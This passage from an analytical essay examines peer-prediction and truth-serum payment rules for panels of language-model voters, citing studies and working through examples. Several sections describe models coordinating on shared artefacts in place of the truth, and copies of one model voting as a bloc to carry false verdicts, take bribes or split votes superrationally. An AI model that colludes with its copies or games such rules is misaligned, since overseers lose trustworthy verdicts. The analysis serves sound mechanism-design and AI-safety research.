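With more than two possible answers, the rule can reward voters for reporting different answers as the same one. If one grader thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to think it deserves 1 or 2. The graders then earn more by agreeing to report 1 in both cases. Shnayder and colleagues proved that honesty pays best if seeing one answer makes a peer less likely than usual to see any other answer. They checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments of 104 assignment questions from online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

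Their solution, the correlated-agreement rule, starts from a table of how each pair of signals is related:

Δ(i, j) = P(voter 1 sees i and voter 2 sees j) − P(voter 1 sees i) × P(voter 2 sees j).

An entry in the table is positive if the two signals occur together more often than they would by chance. The rule then follows Dasgupta and Ghosh, except that two reports count as matching whenever their entry is positive. Grades of 1 and 2 may therefore match, and graders no longer gain by merging them.

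Any pair of reporting strategies earns the sum of some of the entries in the table. Honest reporting includes exactly the positive entries, so no other pair of strategies can earn more. A voter who ignores the signal always includes or excludes whole columns, and earns nothing because each column sums to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness, meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and strategies that ignore the signal pay strictly less.

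The designer needs to know only the signs of the entries, not the full prior, and can estimate them from the reports if there are many questions. Because the rule uses only the signs, it cannot distinguish signals with the same pattern of signs. If "monkey" and "ape" match the same reports, a voter who sees an ape loses nothing by reporting a monkey.

### Mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, derived a whole family of rules from one principle. Each voter receives the mutual information between their reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports reduces uncertainty about the other:

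I(X; Y) = the sum over all pairs (x, y) of P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))].

Here X and Y are the two voters' reports. A voter who distorts a signal before reporting it can lose information about the peer's report but cannot add any. Honest reporting therefore pays at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the peer does. Swapping the labels "yes" and "no" leaves the mutual information unchanged.

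Other measures of information with the same property give other payment rules. One such measure is half the sum of the absolute values in the Δ table. Since the entries add up to zero, this equals the sum of the positive entries, which is what honest voters earn under the correlated-agreement rule.

According to Schoenebeck and Yu, the approach works for any finite set of signals, however they depend on each other. The designer must estimate the probabilities from reports on many similar questions, and Shnayder and colleagues say the guarantee holds in the limit of many questions. For the two honest models in the example, the mutual information is about 0.10 bits per question.

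### An artefact that pays better than the truth

Now suppose that both models can also detect a shared artefact unrelated to the answer, such as formal wording. It is present in half of the questions, and the models agree on whether it is present 95% of the time. If both answer yes when they detect it and no otherwise, they earn far more than by reporting the truth:

| What both models report | Accuracy | Agreement, same question | Agreement, different questions | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | Mutual information (bits) |
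|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Their reading of the truth | 80% | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The opposite of their reading | 20% | 68% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The shared artefact | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The subtraction removes agreement that would also occur between answers to different questions, which is the only kind that constant answers produce. The artefact varies from question to question, and the models' reports vary with it, so the subtraction can't distinguish their agreement from agreement about the truth. The correlated-agreement rule also pays 0.18 for the truth and 0.45 for the artefact, because each positive entry in the Δ table is 0.09 for the truth and 0.225 for the artefact.

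A related rule by Boi Faltings and colleagues has the same weakness. It divides the reward for a match by how common the matching answer is. Voters then earn 1 for constant answers, 1.36 for honest answers and 1.90 for reporting the artefact. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) groups this rule with these two as "peer agreement mechanisms".

Reporting the artefact is an equilibrium. If one model does so, the other earns 0.45 by doing the same and nothing by reporting the truth. Honesty is also an equilibrium, since a single model that switches to the artefact earns nothing instead of 0.18. In a larger panel, suppose a share s of a voter's possible peers report the artefact and the rest are honest. The voter then earns 0.45s by reporting the artefact and 0.18(1 − s) by being honest. The artefact pays more once s exceeds 29%, so a block of copies with less than a third of the votes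 could give everyone else a reason to report it too.

Voters might settle on the same artefact, such as the order of the options, which influenced language models in the experiments on tacit coordination. If yes comes first on some questions and second on others, and every model sees the same order, models that always pick the first option will agree perfectly. They will each earn 0.50, the most that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can pay on yes-or-no questions. A designer can remove this artefact by shuffling the options separately for each voter. Hiding every feature of a question's text is harder, because the voters have to read it. Gao and colleagues note that voters could even hash the description of an item to get a shared signal that is evenly spread over the possible answers.

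### Why honesty can lose although the theorems are correct

The theorems compare every way of turning a voter's signal into a report. In the example, the signal is the model's reading of the truth, so the model can report it, invert it, ignore it or mix these strategies at random. The artefact is a second observation that none of these strategies uses, so the theorems do not cover the strategy of reporting it, which earns 0.45.

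The theorems do apply if the signal includes both observations, but then honest reporting means reporting both, which a yes-or-no ballot doesn't allow. Suppose the designer offers four answers, one for each combination. Mutual information would then be 0.81 bits for the full report and 0.71 for the artefact alone, so adding the truth would earn a little more. The correlated-agreement rule would pay 0.45 in either case. Every pair of reports with the same artefact has a positive entry in the Δ table, even if the two readings of the truth differ, so those readings don't affect the payment.

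Estimating the Δ table from the voters' own reports does not help, because the estimate describes whatever they choose to report. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), which uses peer prediction to score and train language models, makes the same assumption by giving each participant one private answer in its proof.

An artefact can also shape what a model believes. If a model believes formally worded claims are more likely to be true, it is honest when it answers yes to them, whereas a model that answers yes only because it expects others to do so is dishonest. Both cast the same votes and earn the same payments, so the payments cannot show whether a panel that fails is dishonest or mistaken.

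### The cheap-signal argument

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown turned the problem into a general argument against peer prediction. They had in mind peer grading, where students mark each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes work, but anyone can quickly see its length or how many grammatical errors it has. In their model, each voter can observe a high-quality signal with effort or a low-quality one without effort. In the simplest version, all voters see the same low-quality signal, and it is unrelated to the truth.

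The argument covers universal rules, which work for any group of at least three voters without knowledge of how their signals are distributed. Gao and colleagues proved that for every such rule there are situations in which honest reporting of the high-quality signal is not the best equilibrium for all voters. The proof supposes that, of two kinds of signal the rule can elicit, one pays at least as well as the other. If the designer wants the signal that pays no better, voters have no reason to prefer it. The rule can't correct for this because its payments depend only on the reports, not on which signal the designer wants.

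Voters have even more reason to report something other than the truth when the truth takes effort to observe. Suppose an essay's length has exactly the same statistical pattern across voters as its quality. Reporting either one then earns the same payment, but only quality takes effort to observe, so every voter is better off reporting length. Language models face a similar choice, because searching for evidence and reasoning extensively take more computation than reacting to the wording of a question.

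These proofs show that bad situations exist but not that they are common, and they don't cover rules that use knowledge of the signals, such as the one by Miller and colleagues. But that knowledge does not guarantee honesty by itself. If the designer sets the logarithmic payments for honest models that agree 68% of the time, models that report the artefact earn −0.61 on average, more than the −0.90 for honesty. A designer who knew the honest agreement rate could notice that the models were agreeing too often, but would have to act on it outside the payment rule.

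### Paying for costly information

One reply is to raise payments until honest work is worth the effort. Dasgupta and Ghosh do this by multiplying all payments by a factor β that the designer can increase. This works in their model because a voter who makes no effort learns nothing and earns nothing. But if the voter can see an artefact without effort, raising β also raises the reward for reporting it.

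In response to Gao and colleagues, Shnayder and colleagues accepted that voters might base their reports on something other than the intended signal, such as the colour of an image's top-left pixel, and asked when doing so would not earn voters more. Under their rule, it is enough that the positive entries of the Δ table add up to more for the intended signal than for any alternative. In the example, they add up to 0.18 for the intended signal and 0.45 for the alternative, so the condition fails.

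Including the cost of effort c, honest work pays better than the artefact if

β × (payment for the truth − payment for the artefact) > c.

If reporting the artefact earns more than reporting the truth before costs, no value of β satisfies this condition, and a larger β makes the problem worse. If reporting the artefact earns less, a large enough β is enough to satisfy it.

An artefact earns less if voters often disagree about it or if it rarely varies. Suppose the artefact is present in only 10% of the questions and the models still agree on it 95% of the time. They would agree 82% of the time on different questions, so the artefact would earn 0.13 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Honest work would pay better once β exceeded about 20 times its cost, compared with about 6 times without the artefact. The mutual-information rule would still pay more for the artefact (0.22 bits) than for honest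 work (0.10 bits), because it gives more weight to agreement on rare reports. A designer would therefore need to know which artefacts the voters can see before choosing between the rules.

More accurate voters also help. If the models' errors are independent, each model would have to be right more than 97.4% of the time for reporting honestly to earn more than reporting the original artefact. Gao and colleagues preferred spot checks that compare some reports with trusted evaluations, which ties the payment to the signal the designer wants.

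### Correlated errors and the reward for honesty

Correlated errors affect these payments differently from artefacts, because a model that shares another's mistake can report it honestly. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors have correlation r, they agree on a share 0.68 + 0.32r of the questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule then pays more for honesty as the second vote becomes less useful:

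| Error correlation r | Agreement | Payment for honesty | Effective votes from two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 0.39 | 80% | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 94% | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The second row uses the average correlation that Kohli measured between nine models, and the third uses Chen's figure for repeated answers from one model. Correlated errors make honesty more secure, since honesty earns more than the artefact once r exceeds 0.84. Judged by payments alone, two identical copies would be the best possible voters, but when r is that high, two models provide little more information than one.

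Rules that ask for probabilities can lose honesty as well. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2018 rule by Kong and Schoenebeck for voters whose signals are independent once the truth is known. For two voters who report probabilities r₁ and r₂ of yes on a question with even prior odds, the payment is

log₂ {2[r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)]}.

In the example, a model that sees yes assigns it a probability of 80%. If the models' errors are independent, it earns the most by reporting 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, its best report is about 85%, and at 0.375 or above it is 100%. The formula uses the reported probability to predict how often the two models will agree, and models with correlated errors agree more often than their accuracy implies. Each model can therefore improve the prediction by reporting a higher probability. An aggregator that took two reports of 100% at face value would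 treat both as certain, even though each model assigns only 80% and their errors are correlated.

### Limits on any payment rule

Zheng and colleagues asked what a designer must know before any rule can work. They call information elicitable if some payment rule makes honesty a strict equilibrium in every situation the designer considers possible. Most of their results concern rules that pay for each answer separately, including the multi-question rules above.

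They found an exact geometric condition for these rules to work. A voter's average payment for a report is the sum of the possible payments, weighted by the voter's beliefs about the other reports, so the beliefs for which that report pays best form a region with flat boundaries. The rule works only if the beliefs that go with different honest reports always fall into different regions. On a yes-or-no question, a simple payment for agreement puts the boundary at a 50% chance that the peer says yes. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule moves it to the peer's usual rate of yes, which was 10% in the earlier example, so it elicits signals that the simpler payment cannot.

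Another of their theorems also covers more complicated rules, provided that voters use the same strategy on every question. Suppose the designer sees how one voter's reports relate to everyone else's, but with that voter's labels removed. If the designer cannot work out which report means yes, no rule can make honesty strictly best. Designers usually assume that the voters' signals are positively correlated, which tells them which report means yes.

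That assumption connects the voters to each other but not to the truth. Two models that are each right only 20% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of the questions, just as two models that are each right 80% of the time do. The honest reports of both pairs have exactly the same statistics. No payment based on the reports alone can distinguish the two cases, so the designer needs outside evidence that the models are right more often than not.

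The remaining results assume that voters' signals are independent once the truth is known and that the designer is at least slightly unsure how accurate the signals are. With two voters, a designer who wants only a summary of their beliefs, such as the expected value of a price, often cannot get it. If the price could be low, medium or high, two different signals might lead to the same beliefs about the other voter but different expected prices, and the payments could not distinguish between those signals. The designer would have to ask for the probability of each price. Yes-or-no questions avoid this because a single probability describes the whole belief.

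Peer-prediction payments can elicit even full probabilities only if the other voters' signals have a different distribution under each possible truth. Suppose a market can resolve to A, B or void, and the only news source that the other voters read does not distinguish B from void. Their signals then have the same distribution in both cases. A voter who has read the official ruling can tell B from void, but no such payment can guarantee that reporting the difference earns more than concealing it.

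Language models with correlated errors violate the theorems' independence assumption, so the theorems do not describe them exactly. The impossibility still holds for a designer who is unsure whether the models' errors are correlated, because the rule must also work if they are independent. A designer who knew exactly how the errors were related might do better, but would need questions with known answers to measure that relationship.

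## Asking voters to predict the other votes

Voters may have some idea of how their answers are related, even if the mechanism's designer may not. In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed asking each voter for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. His payment rule, the Bayesian truth serum, pays more for answers that are more common than the voters predicted. A later rule uses the same comparison to choose the verdict. In tests so far, neither rule has made panels of language models reliably more accurate than a plain majority vote.

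### The two-part score

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out Prelec's score for a large group. A voter who gives answer k earns

log₂(xₖ / yₖ) + α × [the sum over all answers j of xⱼ log₂(pⱼ / xⱼ)].

Here x is the share of voters who gave an answer, y is the geometric mean of the shares that all voters predicted for it, and p is the share that this voter predicted. The first part, the information score, is positive if the voter's answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The designer chooses the weight α. If α is 1, all the voters' scores add up to zero, whatever they report.

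Prelec proved that honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium in a large enough group of voters. The voters must have a common prior, which the designer need not know, and their signals must be independent given the overall distribution of opinion. Voters who share a misleading source can meet the second condition, because the source shifts the whole distribution. The proof therefore also covers voters who are honest but wrong.

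### Philadelphia in numbers

The Surprisingly Popular rule, from *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017), picks as its verdict the answer that receives more votes than the voters predicted. In the paper's main example, people judged whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because Philadelphia is large and famous.

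They explained the rule with an idealised version of the question. If the statement is false, two thirds of people vote yes, and if it is true, 20 out of 21 do. The voters know these figures and start with odds of seven to five that the statement is true. A yes voter ends up two-thirds confident that it is true, and so predicts a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. A no voter ends up five-sixths confident that it is false and predicts 5/7. The scores in the table use the formula above with α = 1.

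| | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the votes | 67% | 33% |
| Confidence in their own answer | 67% | 83% |
| Predicted share of yes votes | 86% | 71% |
| Information score | −0.27 | 0.89 |
| Prediction score | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.44 | 0.88 |

On average, the voters predict that 19% will vote no, but 33% do. The rule therefore picks no, which is correct. The yes voters lose money, but voting honestly is still their best choice given what they believe, because a yes voter expects an information score of 0.02 from voting yes and −0.79 from voting no.

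Weighting votes by confidence can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and his co-authors constructed a matching question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with exactly the same votes and confidences but different predictions. The correct answer this time is yes. Voters predict a yes share of 42% on average, and the actual share is 67%, so yes is surprisingly popular.

Across 490 questions in their studies of people, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Most predictions on the general-knowledge questions were close to an even split, so the rule could change few verdicts.

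### An informed minority

Both rules favour the truth over a mistaken majority only if some voters know the right answer and expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose the no voters knew about Harrisburg but expected six in seven people to agree with them. The average prediction for no would rise to 38%, above the actual share of 33%, and the Surprisingly Popular rule would pick yes. The truth serum would also give yes voters a higher information score than no voters, 0.50 against 0.36.

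The proof for the Surprisingly Popular rule also assumes that signals are independent once the correct answer is known, a stricter condition than the truth serum's. If a shared source misleads the voters in a way they did not expect, the wrong answer can exceed its predicted share. And a panel with only two or three effective votes is unlikely to include a better-informed minority.

### When every model votes and predicts alike

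Suppose that all the voters are copies of one model, and each votes yes and predicts that 100% will vote yes. The information score, log₂(1/1), and the prediction score are both 0. Neither depends on the truth, so the copies score zero whether they are right or wrong. If they all predict 90% instead, the information score rises to log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 and the prediction score falls to −0.15. The total is still zero if α is 1. With a smaller α, the total is slightly positive for any unanimous answer, true or false.

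The Surprisingly Popular rule can't overturn a unanimous verdict either, because voters can't predict that an answer will get more than 100% of the votes. The four models in Ning Liu's panel all gave the same wrong answer to 14% of the questions in a sample from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test.

Small panels create a different problem, because the large-group formula can reward a lone dissenter even when the majority is correct. Suppose a designer applies it to nine models that all predict a yes share of 99%. If eight vote yes and one votes no, the dissenter scores 3.2, whereas it would have scored zero by voting yes. Prelec wrote a separate formula for smaller groups, and Jens Witkowski and David Parkes later designed a version of the truth serum for small panels.

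The truth serum has an advantage against shared artefacts, because voters can foresee much of the agreement an artefact produces. The earlier example, in which models are right 80% of the time, shows this when extended to a large panel. The truth and the artefact are each present in half of the questions, and the models detect either one with independent errors.

| What every model reports | Agreement between two models | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment | Average information score |
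|---|---|---|---|
| Its reading of the truth | 68% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| An artefact that each model detects correctly 90% of the time | 82% | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| The artefact from the earlier example | 95% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| An artefact that no model ever misreads | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Unlike Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the information score falls once agreement becomes predictable, so reporting the artefact that beat honesty in the earlier example now earns less. But voters still earn more by reporting an artefact than the truth if two models agree on it between 68% and about 88% of the time. Reporting an artefact also remains an equilibrium. If everyone else reports the one with 95% agreement, a lone honest voter averages an information score of −0.46. If α is 1, every row averages zero once the prediction score is included, so the panel as a whole gains nothing by being honest.

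### Code review by four models

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Shuo Liu, 2026) tested whether predictions of the other votes improve the verdicts of four language models on 871 code-review items. The Surprisingly Popular rule and every variant of the truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. A smaller test with 150 questions from three general benchmarks showed the same pattern.

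The differences were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.0039 to 0.031. The test would give exactly these values if each rule departed from the majority's result on only six to nine items and was wrong on all of them. If so, the predictions rarely changed a verdict and made it worse each time they did, so the result would be consistent but based on very few items.

The same rules improved calibration, reducing the average gap between a panel's stated confidence and its accuracy by 21% to 32%. Shuo Liu attributes both results to the rules pulling scores towards the middle, which lowers accuracy somewhat but also reduces overconfidence. A designer could leave verdicts to a majority vote and use these scores to decide which verdicts to check further. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also ranks the Surprisingly Popular rule below majority voting in theory, and proposes an alternative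 called Inverse Surprising Popularity.

### Five rules on four benchmarks

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. For each question and type of prompt, they drew 25 responses per model at each of two temperatures (settings that control how random the output is). Some prompts asked only for an answer, others also asked for the model's confidence, and others asked what percentage of language models would say yes.

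The questions all had two possible answers. They comprised 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, and 100 each from BoolQ (reading-based facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set of forecasts about events after the models' training. The researchers compared majority voting with four other rules:

- taking the answer given with the highest confidence;
- weighting votes by confidence;
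- weighting votes by predicted popularity;
- the Surprisingly Popular rule.

The table averages their results over the models. Each model forms its own panel of 25 answers at the higher temperature. The Com2Sense column leaves out Gemma.

| Accuracy (%) | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20 | 72 | 64 | 51 |
| Majority vote | 19 | 74 | 46 | 50 |
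| Highest confidence | 16 | 72 | 48 | 52 |
| Weighted by confidence | 16 | 74 | 46 | 51 |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 19 | 72 | 44 | 49 |
| Surprisingly Popular | 19 | 74 | 50 | 50 |

No rule consistently beat a single answer. Pooling all five models into a panel of 125 votes did not produce a consistent winner either, and every rule remained at chance on the forecasts. With 100 questions, each model's accuracy is uncertain by up to about ten points in either direction, so the test can rule out large, general gains from these rules but not small ones.

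The fall on Com2Sense is suspiciously large, from 52% accuracy for Qwen3-32B's single answers to 28% for its majority verdicts. For both figures to hold, at least about a third of the votes must have been correct on the questions the majority got wrong. Yet changing the temperature altered the most common answer in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark. The researchers discarded unreadable answers and counted ties as "false", which may account for part of the fall.

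Results on Humanity's Last Exam also need careful interpretation, because its creators rejected questions that leading models could answer, and models therefore do worse than chance on the yes-or-no questions. For the pooled panel, the opposite of the Surprisingly Popular answer was right 80% of the time. This figure mostly reflects how the exam was built, since the opposite of a single answer would also have been right about 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues instead took it as a sign that an answer's surprising popularity was evidence against it.

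An appendix to the paper instead claims large gains for the Surprisingly Popular rule on this exam and losses on BoolQ. The measured accuracies support neither claim. The rule averaged 19.3% on the exam, compared with 18.9% for majority voting, and 74.0% on BoolQ, compared with 73.6%. Only Qwen3-235B clearly gained on the exam, by about two questions out of 35.

### Shared wrong answers

To find the cause, the same researchers drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from two mathematics benchmarks and examined the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the most common wrong answer accounted for 65% to 87% of wrong responses, depending on the model. On the harder AIME competition, the range was 20% to 63%. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

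Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics only because a checker can filter out the wrong ones. Ning Liu's results count against that claim. Without a checker, the candidate answer favoured by several different models was right 56.7% of the time on 30 AIME problems, compared with 36.7% for one model's most common answer. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

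The answer format may explain much of the disagreement, and it also mattered in Chen's tests. Wrong votes on a yes-or-no question all go to the same answer, while on AIME they can scatter across many. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

### Agreement about nothing

To find out whether models agree even without shared knowledge, the researchers generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and told the models to choose A, B, C or D for each one. No answer was correct, yet several pairs of models agreed more often than chance. The highest correlation was 0.35, and the pattern was similar at both temperatures tested.

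Their measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that would arise if two models merely favoured the same letters. The models must therefore have responded similarly to some feature of the strings, which makes that feature a shared artefact. If two models used all four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they agreed on 51% of the strings instead of 25%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay them 0.26 per question, more than the 0.18 that the honest models earned in the yes-or-no example. But 0.35 is the highest value for any pair, and on most real questions models have a better basis for agreement than such artefacts.

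The models' predictions of vote shares also correlated strongly with the actual shares, but their confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. A model can predict similar models by assuming they will answer as it does, without knowing which answer is right. The Surprisingly Popular rule needs a minority that expects the rest to disagree with it, and predictions made this way don't provide one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement as a warning that a question needs outside evidence.

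All five models were open, and stronger closed models might behave differently. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three marked the weakest work higher than human markers did and the strongest work lower, and combining their marks did not remove this shared error. One of the four ways of combining them was a variant of the Surprisingly Popular rule. It chose the mark the models gave the highest average probability, without comparing predictions with actual votes, so it did not test the original rule.

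### Unpaid voters and trained ones

Nobody paid the models in these tests for their answers or predictions, so the results are more about how accurately a designer can infer the truth from votes and predictions than about incentives. They don't show whether the truth serum would stop a model from misreporting when it had something to gain.

Mytsyk and colleagues came closer to testing incentives by using the truth serum's score as a training reward. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions together with a user's opinion. The model produced 64 responses to each question, and training reinforced those with the highest scores. After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of test questions, down from 23%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. On the same questions, the effect was small for three of the four other models they trained.

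The score's two parts did not behave as the theory suggests. Training on the information score alone made the model give the same answer to everything, which can be rewarded when voters predict less agreement than there is, as in the example of copies that predict 90%. Training on the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as training on the full score, even though the prediction score does not depend on the voter's own answer. The researchers could not explain this result. They also point out that the reward favours whatever the model already believes, so it would preserve a mistaken belief.

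## Copies that decide as one, and the price of a bribe

The guarantees behind majority votes, peer prediction and the truth serum all concern equilibria, in which no voter gains by changing only its own report. Copies of one model that follow the same procedure and read the same material vote as a bloc, so one copy cannot change its report without the others changing theirs.

### What a block earns

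Under the simple majority rule, which pays P to everyone who sides with the majority, a block with a share s of the votes earns P whatever it answers if s is more than one half. The block therefore loses nothing by lying, whereas a separate voter who expects the others to be truthful would lose P. This result and the other calculations about blocks below are derived from the payment rule, not from experiments.

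A smaller block can decide the verdict when the other voters disagree among themselves. If a share t of their votes goes to the true answer, the block can carry a false one whenever

t < 1 / (2(1 − s)).

A block with 40% of the votes can make a false answer win if fewer than 83% of the other votes are for the truth, and a block with 30% can do so if fewer than 71% are. Honest mistakes on a hard question could easily produce such a split. However, unlike a majority block, which wins however the others vote, a minority block risks losing the reward unless it can predict the split.

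Some mechanisms divide a fixed fee among the winners instead of paying each of them a fixed reward. A majority bloc can then earn more by lying. A bloc with 60% of the votes receives 60% of the fee if everyone reports the truth, but the whole fee if it lies while the others remain honest.

### A bribe that costs nothing

Separate voters have a different weakness, which Andrew Miller discovered and Buterin described in 2015 as the P + epsilon attack. An attacker who wants a false verdict promises P + ε to everyone who votes for the false answer, where ε is a small extra sum. The promise applies only if the true answer wins. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing. A single voter now faces these payoffs:

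| | You vote for the true answer | You vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the true answer | P | P + ε |
| Most others vote for the false answer | 0 | P |

Voting for the false answer pays more in both rows. Even a voter who is certain the attack will fail earns more by joining it, because the bribe exceeds the lost reward. If everyone reasons this way, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing.

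The attacker does need to make the promise credible, for example by putting the money in a program on a blockchain. With 99 voters and a reward of $1, the program would have to hold a little over $49, since at most 49 people can vote for the losing answer. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gets all of it back.

Commenters in the LessWrong thread *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* objected that the table leaves out a case. If 99 voters are split 50 to 49 in favour of the truth, a truthful voter who switches sides changes the verdict but earns no more, so this split is also an equilibrium. Buterin replied that such an even split could not last among many players, because some will be confused or make mistakes. He preferred to assume that a single voter has no chance of deciding the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for a large crowd of separate voters, but not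 for a majority block, which always decides the outcome.

### The same offer to a majority block

Now suppose that the attacker makes this offer to a majority block that reasons as one. A copy collects P + ε only if it votes for the false answer and the true answer wins. That can't happen when the whole block votes together, so the conditional offer adds nothing to what the block can earn:

| Attacker's offer | Each copy earns if the block votes true | Each copy earns if the block votes false |
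|---|---|---|
| None | P | P |
| P + ε, only if the true answer wins | P | P |
| δ for each false vote, whatever the outcome | P | P + δ |

The attack that works on separate voters gives the block no reason to lie, but any unconditional bribe δ does. Suppose there are 100 voters and the reward is $1. To buy 51 separate voters who expect the truth to win, an attacker must offer each more than $1, or more than $51 in total. Bribing a block with 60 votes at one cent per vote costs 60 cents.

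An interest in the verdict has the same effect as a bribe. Suppose that a voter holds a bet worth V if the false answer wins, has a probability d of deciding the outcome, and otherwise expects the truth to win. Lying pays if

dV > (1 − d)P.

If the reward is $1 and d is one in a thousand, the bet must be worth more than $999. For a majority block d is 1, so a bet of any size is enough.

However, the bet must influence the whole block. A single operator who runs all the copies can give them the same instruction. But if many operators use the same model and only one holds the bet, that operator's copy will receive different instructions from the rest and may no longer belong to the block.

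An interest in the truth can be just as decisive. In a version of the game from the opening post of the LessWrong thread, every player loses one unit if the attack succeeds. A block then earns 10 units per copy for the truth and 9 for the falsehood, so it refuses the conditional offer. In a real system, voters might lose money because a false verdict makes their tokens less valuable. Training that makes a model reluctant to lie could also lead it to refuse. The price of a majority block's vote is therefore whatever the block would lose from a false verdict outside the payment rule, and it is close to zero if the block would lose nothing.

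### Copies that are nearly identical

Whether copies act as one when offered a bribe depends on how each of them reasons. If each copy takes the other votes as fixed, it will find that the false answer pays more in both rows of the P + epsilon table, and the attack will succeed as easily as it would against strangers. If each copy treats its own choice as the choice of all, it will compare only the two unanimous outcomes. Decision theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

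Copies with different prompts or random samples fall somewhere in between. Let m be the probability that a voter assigns to the majority moving with its own vote, and suppose that the majority otherwise votes for the truth. A truthful vote earns P and a false one earns mP on average, so the reward for honesty is only

(1 − m)P.

If m is 0.9 and P is $1, an unconditional bribe of just over ten cents outweighs it.

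The conditional offer changes the comparison. A false vote then earns P + (1 − m)ε, which is more than P unless m is exactly 1. But if a false verdict would also cost the voter an amount w, the voter should refuse the offer when

mw > (1 − m)ε.

If w is ten times ε, an m above 9% is enough. Similarity-based cooperation rests on the same idea, that players can cooperate once they know they are similar enough. For a voter who reasons this way, similarity makes the payment a weaker incentive for honesty but makes the verdict's consequences matter more.

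Superrational voters might even collect the attacker's bribe while the true answer still wins, by having slightly fewer than half of them vote for the false answer. Buterin pointed out that separate voters could not sustain this split, because each would gain by moving entirely to the false answer. Copies avoid that problem, but they have to produce different votes from the same procedure.

Randomising is risky for the copies. If each of 99 copies votes for the false answer with a probability of 40%, that answer will win by accident about 2% of the time, and nearly half of the copies will then earn nothing. With a fixed reward, splitting the votes this way is profitable only if ε is more than about 3% of P. A single operator could avoid the risk by assigning each copy its vote.

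### Giving conspirators a reason to betray each other

One way to prevent collusion is to make conspirators distrust each other. Paul Sztorc's Truthcoin does this by paying the majority more when the vote is closer and taking an equal amount from the minority's deposits. Kauri quotes Sztorc as writing that the reward is highest when 51% of voters agree. Someone invited to join a lie may then suspect that the organiser plans to vote truthfully and take the deposits of everyone who believed the invitation.

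The rule also makes the P + epsilon attack harder. In an almost even vote, the minority loses its entire deposit, so the attacker must promise more than the deposit instead of slightly more than the reward. Buterin noted that the attack would still cost nothing if it succeeded, but only an attacker with very large reserves could make the promise.

A post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog explains how separate voters can overcome their distrust by proving what they will do. Voters first publish a hash of their vote combined with a random number. A conspirator can show the vote and the number to an accomplice, who checks them against the hash. The conspirator can also lock money in a contract that withholds it if anyone shows that the vote changed.

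Copies that can predict each other need no such proof. A copy that considered betraying the others would expect them to do the same, and if they all switched to the truth, none could collect deposits from the conspiracy. Sztorc's rule can even encourage a majority block to vote against everyone else. If a block with 60 of 100 votes chooses the false answer and receives $10 from each of the other 40 voters, each copy gains $6.67. It would not get that money from a unanimous vote for the truth. Honest voters would probably leave such a system, and the block's own tokens could become worthless. The Ethereum Foundation post calls this threat to the token's value only a partial defence.

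Truthcoin also gives more weight to voters whose current and past votes match the verdict, which in theory makes unanimous honesty the only equilibrium. But a majority bloc's votes always match the verdict because they determine it, so the weighting would tend to increase the bloc's influence.

Another proposal lets the next round of voting decide who was right in the current one, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round as well. Buterin considered this fragile, because an attacker who pays the full bribe in one distant round gives voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate. A bloc that keeps its majority from round to round would also judge its own votes.

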